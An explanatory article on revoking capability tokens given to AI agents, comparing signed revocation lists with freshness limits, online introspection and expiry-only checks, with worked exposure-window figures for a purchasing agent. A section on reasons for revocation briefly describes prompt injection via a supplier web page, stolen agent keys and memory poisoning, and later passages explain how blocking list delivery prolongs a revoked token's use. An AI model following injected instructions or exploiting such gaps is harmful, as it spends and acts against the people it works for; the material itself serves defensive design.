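# Revoking capability tokens issued to AI agents: signed lists, online introspection, and when no check is needed

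## What an agent capability token is, and why withdrawing it is difficult

A capability token is a signed credential that states which actions its holder may take, on what, and until when. The holder can be an AI agent, which is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out on outside services, such as reading files, booking travel or buying goods. The issuer, often an authorization server that acts for the company or person behind the agent, signs the token. The agent presents it to a verifier, the service or gateway that permits or refuses each action. Revocation is the issuer's withdrawal of a token before it expires.

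The idea is much older than language models. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), which proposes a token format for agents, traces it to work published in 1966. The usual alternative is an access control list, which each resource keeps to record who may do what. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) prefer tokens because agents may be numerous and short-lived and often hand parts of a task to one another. With lists, every new agent needs an entry at every resource it uses, whereas an agent carries its token with it. Authority granted by a token is harder to withdraw, because the issuer no longer holds the token and can't simply delete it as an administrator would delete a list entry.

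### The fields of a token, and how a verifier accepts one

For example, a company might run a purchasing agent that makes two tool calls a second. Each call goes through a tool gateway, a service that checks the call before it reaches the tool. The company's authorization server gives the agent a token that lasts 15 minutes.

| Field | What it holds | In the purchasing agent's token |
|---|---|---|
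| Identifier | A unique string for this one token | A random identifier |
| Issuer | The party that signed the token | The company's authorization server |
| Audience | The verifier for which the token is meant | The tool gateway |
| Permitted actions | Tools, with limits on their arguments | Search catalogues; order from approved suppliers, up to $500 an order |
| Expiry | The time after which nobody should accept the token | 15 minutes after issue |
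| Holder key | The public key of the agent entitled to use the token | The purchasing agent's public key |

Token formats differ in some of their fields. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) makes the audience a required field. Niyikiza's sample token has no audience field, and the audience goes in a separate proof that the agent signs for each call. *AgentCap* (2026), a research design for authorizing agents at run time, uses a token with thirteen fields, including the agent's declared intent, a trust score and a budget of calls. All three designs encode the token as a JSON Web Token, a compact text format with a header, a set of claims and a signature.

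The gateway can accept such a token offline, without contacting the issuer. For a single token that has not passed through other agents, Niyikiza's procedure comes down to four checks, and the gateway refuses the call if any of them fails:

1. The signature matches the public key of an issuer that the gateway already trusts, and uses an algorithm on the gateway's approved list.
2. The token has not expired, its issue time does not lie in the future (beyond a tolerance of about 30 seconds), and its total lifetime does not exceed the gateway's maximum.
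3. The token lists the requested tool, and every argument satisfies its limit. Once a token limits any argument of a tool, the gateway must also refuse arguments that the token does not name.
4. The agent has signed a fresh proof with its private key. The proof contains the token's identifier, the tool, the exact arguments and a timestamp within about 30 seconds of the gateway's clock.

The last check is proof of possession. Whoever presents the token must provide a signature showing that they hold the private key to which the issuer bound it, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) uses DPoP, an existing OAuth method for binding tokens to keys, for the same purpose, and creates the agent's key in secure hardware.

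Someone who intercepts a proof could replay it within the time window, so for irreversible actions, such as ordering goods, Niyikiza requires the gateway to record which proofs it has already accepted. A single gateway can keep this record itself, while a deployment with several gateways has to share it among them. The check remains offline in both cases because the issuer takes no part.

Many formats also allow attenuation, in which a holder derives a new token with the same authority as its parent or less. In Niyikiza's example, the parent token lets an agent read either of two reports and search an index for an hour, and the derived token lets another agent read one of the reports for half an hour. The first agent signs the derived token itself and need not notify the issuer. Such hand-overs produce sequences of tokens called delegation chains, which are harder to revoke because the issuer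 may not know about every token in them.

### The standing of the specifications

Most specifications written for agents are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has not endorsed them. Each version expires after at most six months, and every draft carries a standard notice that it should be cited only as work in progress.

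Niyikiza's draft reached version 01 in June 2026 and expires on 17 December 2026. The IETF's document tracker listed it as an individual draft with no publication stream, so no working group had adopted it. Niyikiza asked the OAuth working group whether members considered the problem within the group's scope. Singla's AIP draft, a framework of more than 200 pages, had the same status at version 03, which is also from June and expires on 12 December 2026.

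Two other drafts share the name Agent Identity Protocol. The initial version of Cao and Arango Gutierrez's (2026) draft, *Agent Identity Protocol*, was set to expire on 17 September 2026, and Prakash's (2026), *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, on 28 September. The tracker marks another proposal, *AgentID*, as expired. Some consolidation may be coming, since *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a draft dated September, shares Niyikiza's approach and has the stated aim of converging with that format. Until a working group adopts one of these drafts, field names and rules can change between versions, and two products that follow "the draft" may not interoperate.

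### Why a valid signature is silent about revocation

The company revokes the purchasing agent's token sixty seconds after the authorization server issues it. The agent's next call reaches the gateway half a second later. If the gateway makes only the four offline checks, it accepts the call.

The reason is easiest to see from the inputs. The gateway's decision is a function of five things:

accept = f(token, issuer's public key, request, proof, current time)

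Revocation changes a record at the issuer, but the verifier's check of the token doesn't use that record. The token's bytes are unchanged, so the signature still matches, and the agent still has its private key and can sign fresh proofs. The token therefore keeps passing the check until it expires. A signature establishes only that the issuer approved these claims at the moment of signing and that nobody has altered them since, so the verifier has to learn of a later revocation some other way. The gateway in *AgentCap* authenticates the fixed claims from the signature, then separately checks what can change, including revocation and the remaining call budget.

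The exposure window is the longest time for which a verifier can still accept a revoked token. If the verifier makes only the offline checks, the window runs from revocation to expiry, which here is 900 − 60 = 840 seconds, long enough for 1,680 calls. If one call in a hundred places an order at the $500 limit, the agent can spend about $8,400 after the company has withdrawn its permission. The limit applies to each order, so it does not cap the total. The window also excludes anything the agent did between going wrong and someone noticing, and no method of checking revocation can shorten that delay.

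One blunt way to alter the inputs is to have the gateway stop trusting the issuer's public key, so that every token signed with that key fails at the first check. Niyikiza recommends replacing the key when an attacker has stolen the issuer's signing key. Doing so to stop one misbehaving agent would also stop every other agent whose token depends on that key, and the instruction to drop the key must still reach each gateway, which is the original problem.

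### Telling the issuer, and reaching the verifier

OAuth, a widely used framework that gives applications limited access to a user's accounts, has had a standard revocation method since 2013. Unlike the agent drafts, it went through IETF review and is a Proposed Standard. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a web address at the issuer to which a client, the program that obtained the token, can send a token it no longer needs. The issuer verifies the client's identity, confirms that it issued the token to that client, and invalidates the token. It replies with status code 200 if this succeeds or if the token was already invalid. If the reply is a 503, the client must assume that the token still exists and may try again later.

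This exchange takes place between the client and the issuer. The verifier also needs to learn of the revocation, and RFC 7009 does not define a step for that. It describes invalidation as immediate but adds that, in practice, some servers may learn of it before others. The length of the delay depends on the kind of token. Some tokens are handles, strings that point to a record at the issuer. A verifier has to ask the issuer what a handle means every time, so it learns of the revocation at the next use. A self-contained token carries its permissions inside it, so the verifier does not need to ask. For these tokens, RFC 7009 mentions two remedies, either short lifetimes or some further exchange between issuer and verifier, for which no standard existed at the time. Subramanian and Sengupta cite RFC 7009 as though revocations were then expected to spread to the relevant services, which may well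 happen, but only if somebody builds the mechanism.

Capability tokens for agents are usually self-contained. Niyikiza explains that this suits agents that call tools in rapid succession, work across organizational boundaries or have an intermittent connection. But the same property also separates the two acts of revocation.

RFC 7009 also assumes a cooperative client. It requires the client to stop using the token after a 200 reply, which is enough when an honest agent has finished early. This requirement doesn't stop a thief from using the token, and an agent under an attacker's control has no reason to report itself. RFC 7009 acknowledges that the method is not a defence against token theft, and it lets issuers revoke tokens on their own initiative.

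In Singla's AIP draft, an authorized party, such as the person or organization the agent acts for, submits a signed revocation to a registry of agents. The revocation names an agent or its principal rather than a single token, and can withdraw all permissions or only particular ones. Submitting it doesn't require the agent's cooperation, but the verifier must still consult the registry's information before it can enforce the revocation.

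### Reasons for revoking an agent's token

Of the reasons to revoke a token, prompt injection is the most specific to agents. An attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a supplier's web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The purchasing agent still has its own key and token, so it passes the proof-of-possession check on every call. The token limits the damage, because the gateway refuses orders above $500 and calls to tools the token doesn't cover. But Niyikiza concedes that such tokens do not control which permitted calls an agent makes, in what order or how often, so the gateway would accept a series of unwanted orders if each was permitted.

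A stolen private key defeats proof of possession because the thief can use it to sign valid proofs. The thief then has the token's full authority until the token expires or someone revokes it. A token can also grant too much by mistake, with no attacker involved. If someone types $5,000 instead of $500 and the issuer signs the token, correcting the amount in that token would invalidate the signature.

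A cancelled task is the most ordinary reason to revoke a token. Subramanian and Sengupta describe a travel-planning agent that has a budget of $5,000 and gives narrower tokens to agents for flights and hotels. If the traveller revises the plan, the planning agent revokes those tokens and issues new ones. Once the traveller approves the bookings, the planning agent replaces the tokens that allow only reservations with tokens that allow payment, and revokes the old ones. The traveller can also revoke the planning agent's own token as an "emergency stop", which works when the booking services check whether that token has been revoked. Revocation is routine in this design, and a verifier might have to handle it several times in one trip.

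Other designers add more reasons for revocation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) includes changes to the model or prompt, removal of a tool, abnormal call patterns and memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what an agent has stored for later use. It rates revoking an agent's access as harder than revoking a departing employee's. *Agent Authenticator* adds a failed repeat check of the agent's attestation, the evidence that its key can be trusted. Singla's AIP draft has ten reason codes, including a compromised key, a completed task and a policy violation, but none specifically for prompt injection. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) calls for quick revocation of compromised credentials and those an agent no longer needs.

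Revocation is much more urgent when an attacker holds the token than when a task is cancelled. If the task is cancelled and the agent cooperates, it stops by itself, so a ten-minute delay before the revocation reaches the gateway probably does no harm. An attacker who expects revocation will use the token during those ten minutes.

### Fresh information or independence from the issuer

A verifier can handle revocation in three ways. It can keep a revocation list, which is the issuer's signed and dated list of unexpired tokens it has revoked, and stop accepting the list once it is older than a set age, called the freshness limit. It can use introspection, which means asking the issuer at the time of use whether the token is still active. Or it can use expiry-only mode, which means checking the token's signature and expiry time but not whether it has been revoked.

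The more recent the verifier's information has to be, the more often the verifier depends on the issuer. Introspection gives the most current information, but the verifier needs a response from the issuer for every call it checks this way. With a signed list, the verifier needs the issuer only at each update, and the list becomes out of date between updates. In expiry-only mode, the verifier doesn't need the issuer to check a call, but its information is as old as the token.

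Designers disagree about whether to favour online checks or offline verification. Subramanian and Sengupta consider revocation "extremely hard or even impossible" when validation is purely offline. They think network access is now common enough that an online check is worth the delay in most cases, although they measure neither the delay nor how often the check would be unavailable. In Niyikiza's view, offline verification inherently prevents the revocation of individual tokens. Niyikiza's draft includes no mechanism for revoking them and recommends short lifetimes.

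After the purchasing agent's token is revoked, the agent can make up to two more calls for every second that passes before the gateway receives notice. Introspection on every call would send the authorization server two queries a second, or 1,800 over the full life of one token, and each call would have to wait for an answer.

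## The case for signed revocation lists with a freshness limit

A gateway that fetches a signed revocation list every ten seconds contacts the authorization server 90 times in 15 minutes, however many calls it handles. Introspection on every call would take 1,800 queries in that time for the purchasing agent alone, and 1.8 million for a thousand agents like it. Introspection requires fewer requests only if the gateway receives less than one call every ten seconds.

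A list also lets the gateway check each token in its own memory instead of querying the authorization server. The agent doesn't have to wait for the server to reply, and it can keep working if the server is down for a few seconds. Local checks also don't reveal to the server which tokens the gateway receives or when, as introspection queries do.

A gateway with a revocation list receives notice of revocations between decisions, and the freshness limit caps the delay. Niyikiza's claim that offline verification rules out revoking individual tokens applies to a verifier that never receives anything from the issuer.

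### Dated lists in SPKI and X.509

SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure) was an experimental 1990s design for certificates that grant a permission to the holder of a key, much as capability tokens do. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, RFC 2693, 1999) compares several ways to revoke such a permission before it expires, including one that SPKI excludes.

Early revocation lists worked like the books that supermarket cashiers once used to check for bad cheque accounts and, later, bad credit cards. Cashiers replaced the book whenever a new edition arrived. Each revocation list had a sequence number but no expiry date, and a verifier used the latest list it had received. If no newer list arrived, the verifier couldn't tell whether none existed or somebody had blocked it. An attacker who could block network traffic could therefore keep a revoked certificate in use without breaking any cryptography.

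SPKI allows revocation lists only if the certificate names the key that will sign the list, each list carries validity dates, and the dates of successive lists don't overlap. A verifier can't accept the certificate without a current list, so blocking delivery of new lists helps an attacker only until the verifier's current list expires.

The ban on overlap ensures that only one list is valid at a time, so verifiers with accurate clocks reach the same decision at the same moment. But an issuer that has just signed a list valid for an hour must wait an hour before a new revocation can take effect, however urgent it is.

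SPKI also offers revalidations, which are dated statements that a certificate is still good. Any dated statement takes time to reach the verifier, so its validity period can't be zero. For issuers that want no delay, SPKI offers a one-time revalidation. The verifier sends a random number and receives it back in a signed answer that is good for one decision. Introspection resembles this method. Ellison's remaining option is to make the certificate short-lived, which always requires fewer signature checks than a certificate plus an online test.

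Ellison treats how long a list should stay valid as a matter of risk management. The issuer has to decide how long it can tolerate other people acting on a statement it knows to be false, and that will probably depend on expected losses. Ellison also reports an objection from the cryptographer Ron Rivest, who argued that in commerce the verifier takes the risk by accepting a certificate and so should decide how recent the evidence must be. For agents, the risk can fall on either side. If an outside supplier accepts a revoked token, the company may have to pay even though the supplier chose the freshness limit. It therefore makes sense for the issuer to put an expiry time on each list and for the verifier to apply a stricter limit where it wants one.

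X.509, the certificate format used by secure websites, has the best-known revocation lists. RFC 5280, in a definition reproduced in CAcert's *Glossary*, defines such a list as a signed, time-stamped list that identifies each revoked certificate by its serial number and is freely available in a public repository. The list also has a field for the time of the next update. An IETF draft on certificates for internet routing restates that each new list has a higher number than the one before.

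Unlike SPKI lists, X.509 lists can overlap. In Microsoft's certificate software, a list stays valid for one publication period plus an overlap and an allowance for clock error (Microsoft, *How EffectiveDate (thisupdate), NextUpdate and NextCRLPublish are calculated*). The overlap gives verifiers time to fetch the new list before the old one expires, and lets an issuer publish an urgent revocation early. During the overlap, two validly signed lists exist, but only the newer one contains the latest revocations. The verifier needs the list number to tell them apart.

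### From a revocation to a refused call

Legant, an open-source authorization program for AI agents, publishes a list of this kind as a web feed. Applied to the purchasing agent, it would work as follows:

1. The company revokes the token, and the authorization server records the revocation in its database.
2. The server collects the identifiers of all tokens that it has revoked and that have not yet expired. It adds its own name, the signing time, an expiry time one minute later and a version number, and signs the result with a key from the set it uses for tokens.
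3. The gateway fetches the list in the background. The sample code polls every ten seconds.
4. The gateway checks the signature, issuer and expiry time. If the version number is lower than that of the list in memory, it discards the new arrival and keeps the list it has.
5. When the agent makes a call, the gateway runs its usual checks on the token and then looks for the identifier in the list. If it finds the identifier, it refuses the call.

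The signature proves who made the list, but an outdated list still has a valid signature. If the company revoked the token 20 seconds ago, a list from 40 seconds ago doesn't include it. An attacker or a badly configured cache might deliver that older list after the gateway has received a newer one. The gateway checks the version number and rejects the older list.

Version numbers don't help a gateway that has never received the newer list, or one that has restarted and lost its record of which version it last held. A freshness limit works in both cases because it depends only on the list's signing time and the current time.

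Because the list is signed, the server that delivers it doesn't have to be trustworthy. A content delivery network, which keeps copies of files on servers in many places, can serve the list to thousands of gateways, but it can't add or remove a revocation without invalidating the signature. It can only withhold the list or serve an old copy. In Legant, a list also can't grant anything, because it can only add a reason for refusal to the gateway's existing checks.

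### Identifiers or bits

A list of identifiers stays short if tokens are short-lived, because the company can remove an identifier as soon as its token expires. If the company revokes one token a second and every token lasts 900 seconds, the list never has more than about 900 entries. With 128-bit identifiers, that is about 14 kB in binary form. Legant gives the general bound as the revocation rate multiplied by the longest token lifetime.

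*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) uses list positions instead of identifiers. When the issuer creates a token, it assigns the token a position in a list and writes that position and the list's web address into the token. The list is an array of bits, where 0 means the token at that position is valid and 1 means the issuer has revoked it. An issuer that also wants to suspend tokens temporarily, perhaps while it investigates an agent's behaviour, can use two bits per token. The issuer compresses the array, signs it together with the signing time, and publishes it.

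At one bit each, a million tokens take 125 kB before compression. Identifiers of 128 bits would take less space than that if the issuer had revoked fewer than one token in 128. Compression reverses the result, because long runs of zeros shrink well and random identifiers hardly shrink at all. Looker and colleagues compare the compressed sizes for one million tokens, without signatures or other metadata:

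| Share of tokens revoked | Array of bits | List of identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 442 bytes | 1.6 KB |
| 0.1% | 2.2 KB | 16.4 KB |
| 1% | 13.7 KB | 157.7 KB |
| 50% | 122.1 KB | 7.6 MB |

How the two formats grow is more important than the difference between 2 KB and 16 KB every ten seconds, which is probably insignificant for a gateway in a data centre. A list of identifiers grows with the number of revocations, while an array of bits grows with the number of tokens issued. Looker and colleagues advise issuers against giving two tokens the same position, so an issuer that creates 1,000 tokens a second would use a million positions in less than 17 minutes. It would have to keep opening new lists and retiring old ones, which is easier if it groups tokens by expiry date, as the draft suggests. The plain list of identifiers is simpler for short-lived agent tokens that issuers seldom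 revoke. The bit array is better for large numbers of long-lived credentials, and its design goals include government systems with millions of them.

The Token Status List, developed by the IETF's OAuth working group, is much closer to publication as a standard than the drafts written for agents. The IETF gave it final approval on 4 June 2026, according to the document history of the IETF's *Token Status List (TSL)* (2026), and version 21 followed later that month. It is now with the RFC Editor, which prepares approved documents for publication, and will become a Proposed Standard, the same status as RFC 7009. Its technical content is therefore unlikely to change much, although it doesn't yet have an RFC number.

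The review also made one rule stricter. Version 15 recommended that verifiers reject a token whose position was outside the list. Orie Steele, an IETF area director, asked what it would mean to accept a token whose status was unknown, and the current version requires them to reject it.

### What the issuer can still observe

When a verifier fetches the whole list, the request doesn't reveal which token it is checking. Looker and colleagues call this herd privacy, and it improves with more tokens in the list. The issuer can still see from the network address which verifier fetched the list. It could also track individual tokens by giving each one its own list, or its own web address for a shared list. A verifier that handles many tokens could detect this from the unusual number of lists. If a third party hosts the list, the issuer doesn't see the requests.

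This protection may matter little for the purchasing agent, since the company runs both the authorization server and the gateway and probably wants a record of each call. It matters more when a separate provider issues tokens for many companies, because introspection could let that provider learn which services each company's agents use and how often.

Revocation lists also disclose information. Anyone who can fetch a public list of identifiers can count the entries, and a sudden rise might reveal a security incident. A bit array also hints at how many tokens have been issued. Looker and colleagues suggest using random positions and decoy entries to hide the real figures.

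### Why a missing revocation statement proves nothing

An issuer could also sign a separate statement for each revocation. *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026) defines such a statement for records that authorize an agent's actions. The statement gives the record's type and identifier, a hash of the authorized action, the party that revoked it, the time and, if known, the reason. The verifier must already have the revoking party's public key, since otherwise anyone could make a key and sign a revocation. Both the identifier and the hash must match, so an attacker can't reuse a genuine revocation of one action to block another.

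The company could send a statement of this kind directly to a supplier that doesn't fetch its list. The supplier could check it without a network connection and refuse the agent from then on. But a supplier with no statement can't tell whether the company has revoked nothing, the message was lost, or a thief presenting the token blocked it. Under Schrock's rules, a search that finds no valid statement means only that the verifier's own collection doesn't contain one.

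Because a revocation list is complete, it can also show that a token has not been revoked. The issuer signs a statement that the list contains every unexpired token it had revoked by a certain time, so an unexpired token missing from the list was still valid at that time, according to the issuer. This assurance weakens as the list ages, because the issuer may have revoked the token just after signing the list.

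Schrock forbids verifiers to ignore a revocation because it is old, and requires recent evidence only for the claim that something has *not* been revoked. By the same reasoning, a list's freshness limit matters only for tokens that the list doesn't contain. Once a gateway has found a token among the permanent revocations in a properly signed list, it should keep refusing that token even after the list has passed its freshness limit.

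### How long a revoked token can still pass

Two numbers determine the exposure window when a gateway relies on a list:

- *p* is the publication delay. Every list that the issuer signs at least *p* seconds after a revocation includes it.
- *A* is the freshness limit in seconds, counted from the list's signing time.

Suppose that the company revokes the token at time *r*. Any list that omits the revocation must have a signing time before *r + p*. The gateway stops relying on that list *A* seconds after signing at the latest, which is before *r + p + A*. From then on it needs a newer list, and every newer list that it can accept includes the revocation. If the gateway's clock may run behind the issuer's by up to *e* seconds, it may use the old list for that much longer. The token's own expiry also ends the exposure, so:

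exposure window < min(p + A + e, time left until the token expires)

The expiry check has a small clock error, which the formula leaves out. The polling interval doesn't appear in the formula because the bound holds even if every fetch fails after the revocation. An attacker who blocks the lists can extend the exposure only up to the limit. Whether the gateway refuses a call when it has no acceptable list is a separate choice, but the bound depends on it refusing.

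In normal operation the delay is shorter and does depend on polling. Legant's server may reuse a list for up to five seconds before it signs a new one. Suppose the server signs a list 0.1 seconds before a revocation, and the gateway polls 4.9 seconds after the revocation. The gateway receives the old list, which does not include the revoked token. It polls again ten seconds later and starts to refuse the token 14.9 seconds after the revocation. The longest normal delay is thus about 15 seconds, plus the time to transfer the list.

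Legant also has an optional setting that makes the gateway refuse tokens when the list is staler than a chosen bound, which is 30 seconds in its sample code. Its documentation doesn't specify whether the 30 seconds run from signing or from the last successful fetch. If each newly signed list contains all revocations up to that moment, *p* is close to zero, and the settings give these results for the purchasing agent's token:

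| Situation | Longest exposure, apart from clock error and transfer time |
|---|---|
| Polls succeed | 15 seconds |
| Polls fail, 30-second limit counted from signing | 30 seconds |
| Polls fail, 30-second limit counted from the last fetch | 35 seconds |
| Polls fail, no limit (the default) | 840 seconds, when the token expires |

Counting the freshness limit from signing is safer than counting from the last fetch, because fetching an old list again doesn't restart the limit. Suppose a faulty cache returns the same old list at every poll. The version number hasn't fallen, so the gateway accepts the list each time. If the limit were counted from the last fetch, it would restart at every poll, and the gateway would keep using the old list until the list's own expiry time, one minute after signing.

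The 840 seconds in the last row are no better than having no list. Unless the operator switches on the freshness limit, a product can therefore publish signed lists and poll them every ten seconds but still give no guarantee against an attacker who blocks them. Even 30 seconds may be long for an agent. API Evangelist (2026), a site about software interfaces, repeats an estimate that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in that time, while a person takes two or three meaningful actions.

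The freshness limit also determines how long an outage the gateway can tolerate. A fetched list may already be five seconds old, so it reaches the 30-second limit between 25 and 30 seconds after the fetch. The gateway can miss one poll safely, but if it misses two, it may have to refuse calls for up to five seconds before the third poll. To keep working through a five-minute outage, it would need a limit of at least 315 seconds. Any increase in the limit gives an attacker who blocks the lists the same amount of extra time to use a revoked token, because the gateway can't distinguish blocking from an outage.

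The Token Status List draft supports a freshness limit but doesn't set one. Looker and colleagues require every list to include its signing time. They also recommend including an expiry time, after which the verifier must not rely on the list, and a caching time, after which it should fetch a new one. The verifier may count the caching time from the fetch, which spreads the load on the server, or from signing, which gives more recent information. In the draft's sample list, the caching time is 12 hours and the expiry time is 7,000 days after signing. These values only illustrate the format, but a developer who copied them would let an attacker replay an old list for about 19 years. Verifiers for agents need to set their own limit on how long ago a list was signed, which the draft allows.

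### Lists in two drafts for agents

Singla's AIP draft uses lists for Tier 1, the lowest of its three security levels. The verifier checks the registry's list, which must meet a 15-minute update requirement. Tiers 2 and 3 require a live query to the registry for each interaction. The riskiest permission the agent requests determines the tier, and operators may not choose Tier 1 just because it is faster or more reliable.

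If a revocation can take the full 15 minutes to enter the list, *p* alone is 900 seconds. The purchasing agent's token would have expired by then, so the list guarantees nothing beyond expiry for a single token with that lifetime. The list is still useful in Singla's design because agents there issue their own credential tokens, so a compromised agent that still has its private key could replace an expired token with a new one. Revoking the agent itself, rather than one of its tokens, prevents the new token from working, and the list carries that revocation to Tier 1 verifiers.

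Coetzee (2026), in *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, uses the Token Status List and is stricter about keeping the check local. The draft, an individual submission at version 03, forbids the gateway to fetch status information while deciding on a call. The gateway must use its cached lists to check every token in the delegation chain that refers to a status list. It refuses the call if the issuer has revoked or suspended any of these tokens, or if a list is missing, expired or unsigned.

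Tokens that authorize a single transaction should last only seconds, so the lists matter mainly for the longer-lived tokens from which an agent derives the short-lived ones. The rule against fetching also means that a gateway must refuse any token whose list it has never loaded. As an optional feature of the Token Status List, the issuer can publish an index of all its lists so that gateways can load them before the first token arrives. Coetzee's rules for status lists don't set a maximum age. They rely on the expiry time that the issuer writes into the list, so an issuer that sets a distant expiry time could leave a gateway with very old information.

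### Push notices

An issuer can also notify verifiers as soon as it revokes a token, so they don't have to wait for the next poll. The Shared Signals Framework, which the OpenID Foundation completed in August 2025, defines how services send one another signed messages about security events. A companion specification includes an event for credential changes such as revocation.

Ardur's *Revocation Model v0.1*, part of a protocol for governing software while it runs, combines these notices with the Token Status List. When a notice arrives, the verifier checks that it is genuine, works out which of its stored tokens are affected, and fetches the status list as soon as it can. It sets the affected tokens aside until it has read the new list, but the notice alone does not change their status. This could cut the normal delay from Legant's 15 seconds to the time needed to deliver one message and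 fetch one list.

When a gateway fetches the list after a revocation notice, the fetch has to bypass any cache. Otherwise, if the notice arrived one second after the revocation, Legant's server might return a list it had signed three seconds earlier, without the new entry. Setting the affected tokens aside avoids this problem only if the gateway waits for a list signed after the revocation.

Notices shorten the normal delay, but they don't change the bound of *p + A*. The network may fail to deliver a notice, or an attacker may block it. Even a notice that arrives may have no effect, because Ardur leaves each deployment to work out which tokens an event concerns, and the deployment may get this wrong. Software may also drop notices deliberately. The event service in Legant's *live* (2026) package discards events for any recipient that reads too slowly, so that it never holds up requests,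 though this service supplies an administrator's console rather than the gateways.

A verifier that relied on revocation notices alone couldn't detect a missing one, because it also receives nothing when the issuer has revoked nothing. Polling for the regular list solves this problem. The verifier expects a reply to each poll, so it detects a failed one, and the next successful poll delivers every missed revocation that still matters.

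## The case for authenticated online introspection

With Legant's ten-second polling, the purchasing agent can keep working for about 15 seconds after the company revokes its token, which is long enough for 30 calls. If the gateway instead checks the token with the authorization server on every call, it rejects the first call after the revocation. The company doesn't have to choose a freshness limit or estimate how much damage an attacker could do within it.

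Introspection also lets the issuer consider facts that aren't in the token. The purchasing agent's token limits each order to $500, but it can't record how much the agent has spent, because any change would invalidate the signature. The authorization server could keep a running total across all the company's gateways and stop the agent at $2,000. It could also refuse because the employee who started the task has left, or because a monitoring system has just raised an alert. With a signed list, the server could respond to the same facts by revoking the token, but an agent that placed an order with every call could spend another $15,000 in the 15 seconds before the revocation reached the gateway.

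### A query and its answer

Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, defines the standard query, also known as RFC 7662. It is a Proposed Standard, like RFC 7009. The gateway first makes its own offline checks, which weed out forged and expired tokens without troubling the issuer. It then sends the token to the introspection endpoint, a web address at the authorization server. For the purchasing agent, with short stand-ins for the two credentials, the request might look like this:

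```
POST /introspect HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.company.example
Accept: application/json
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded
Authorization: Bearer gateway-credential

token=purchasing-agent-token
```

If the token is still good, the server replies:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "active": true,
  "client_id": "purchasing-agent",
  "scope": "catalogue.search order.create",
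  "aud": "tool-gateway",
  "iat": 1791360000,
  "exp": 1791360900,
  "jti": "7f3a91c2"
}
```

Only the `active` field is required in the server's response. Optional fields identify the client, its permissions, the intended verifier and the token, and give the times when the token was issued and expires, in seconds since 1970. Before responding, the server must make every check that applies to the token, including its signature, its start and expiry times, whether it has been revoked, and whether the requesting gateway may accept it. The server can also give different gateways different responses. For example, a gateway that handles only catalogue searches doesn't need to receive the agent's permission to place orders.

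The gateway still needs its other checks after it receives an active answer. It would get the same answer if a thief presented a copy of the token, so it must also verify the agent's proof of possession. The `scope` field holds only a list of words, so the gateway has to read the $500 limit from the token itself, unless the issuer adds a field for it.

The standard request also omits the action the agent wants to take. It contains the token and, optionally, a hint about the token's type. Richer allows further parameters, such as the client's network address, but leaves others to define them. To let the authorization server enforce a $2,000 total, the company would have to make its gateways also send the amount of each order.

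### What an inactive answer discloses

After the revocation, the body of the reply is just `{"active": false}`. The status code is still 200, because the query succeeded. The server gives the same answer for a token that has expired, that it doesn't recognize, or that this gateway isn't allowed to ask about. Richer advises against adding a reason, so that outsiders learn as little as possible about the server's records. A server that lacks the information to decide whether a token is active should also answer that it is inactive.

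The gateway's own checks have already ruled out an invalid signature and an expired token as causes, so the company has probably revoked the token. But the gateway may instead lack permission to query the token's status, or the server may have lost the record. The gateway should refuse the call in each case. An operator who wants to know the cause must look in the issuer's records.

The server should return `"active": false` for an unknown token identifier, as it does for a revoked one. If it only searched its record of revocations, it might report a token it had never issued as active. The issuer may also have no record of a token that one agent derived offline for another. The gateway then has to ask about the parent token that the issuer signed, or send the whole chain to a server that can check it.

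Singla's AIP draft handles unknown identifiers differently. The verifier queries the registry about an agent rather than a token, and the registry returns status 200 for every registered agent, revoked or not, and 404 for an unknown one. Anyone who can query the registry can therefore learn whether an agent is registered. Guessing identifiers is impractical because each ends in 128 bits of hexadecimal digits, but someone who has seen one in a token can check it. Developers also need to handle the 404 carefully, because software often treats it as a failed web request, and a gateway that permits calls after failed requests would admit an unregistered agent.

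### Authentication in both directions

Richer requires the server to authenticate any gateway that uses the endpoint. If the endpoint were open, an attacker could submit guessed tokens until the server reported one as active. This mainly endangers handles, since nobody can guess a valid signature.

For capability tokens, theft is the more realistic problem. A thief who has the purchasing agent's token but not the agent's private key can't use the token at the gateway. But the thief could query an open introspection endpoint every few seconds to learn when the company revoked the token, and so whether it had noticed the theft. If the token were a handle, the response could also reveal the agent's permissions and the name of the user it acts for.

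RFC 7662 leaves a gap here because it lets a gateway use an access token that doesn't identify the gateway. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Response for OAuth Token Introspection* (RFC 9701), by Lodderstedt and Dzhuvinov, closes this gap for servers that follow it. Such a server must authenticate every caller and reject anonymous requests with status 400. It must also determine whether the caller is an intended recipient of the token, so one supplier can't look up a token meant for another. For formats without an audience field, such as Niyikiza's, the server needs a separate record of which permissions belong to which gateways.

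An agent that accepts work from other agents may obtain its own tokens and also receive theirs. Richer allows the software to use the same credentials for both roles, but warns that this can blur the roles, and lets the server require separate credentials. Separate credentials are safer for agents because an attacker who steals the credentials for obtaining tokens can't use them to inspect other agents' tokens.

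The gateway must also know that the answer comes from the issuer. An attacker who could reply in the server's place would answer `"active": true` every time, and the gateway would keep accepting revoked tokens. Richer therefore requires the gateway to connect over TLS, the encryption that secure websites use, and to check the server's certificate.

TLS protects the answer only in transit. Once it arrives, it is plain data that the gateway could have written itself. Under RFC 9701, the gateway can request a signed answer that names the issuer and the gateway, gives the time of creation, and contains the usual introspection result. The RFC is meant partly for issuers that accept liability for their answers. A supplier that ships $500 worth of goods could keep the signed answer as evidence that the company's server reported the token as active at the time.

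A signed refusal is weaker evidence. The result for an inactive token must contain only `"active": false`, so it doesn't identify the token. Unless the server adds an identifier elsewhere in the signed answer, the supplier can't later prove which token the refusal was for.

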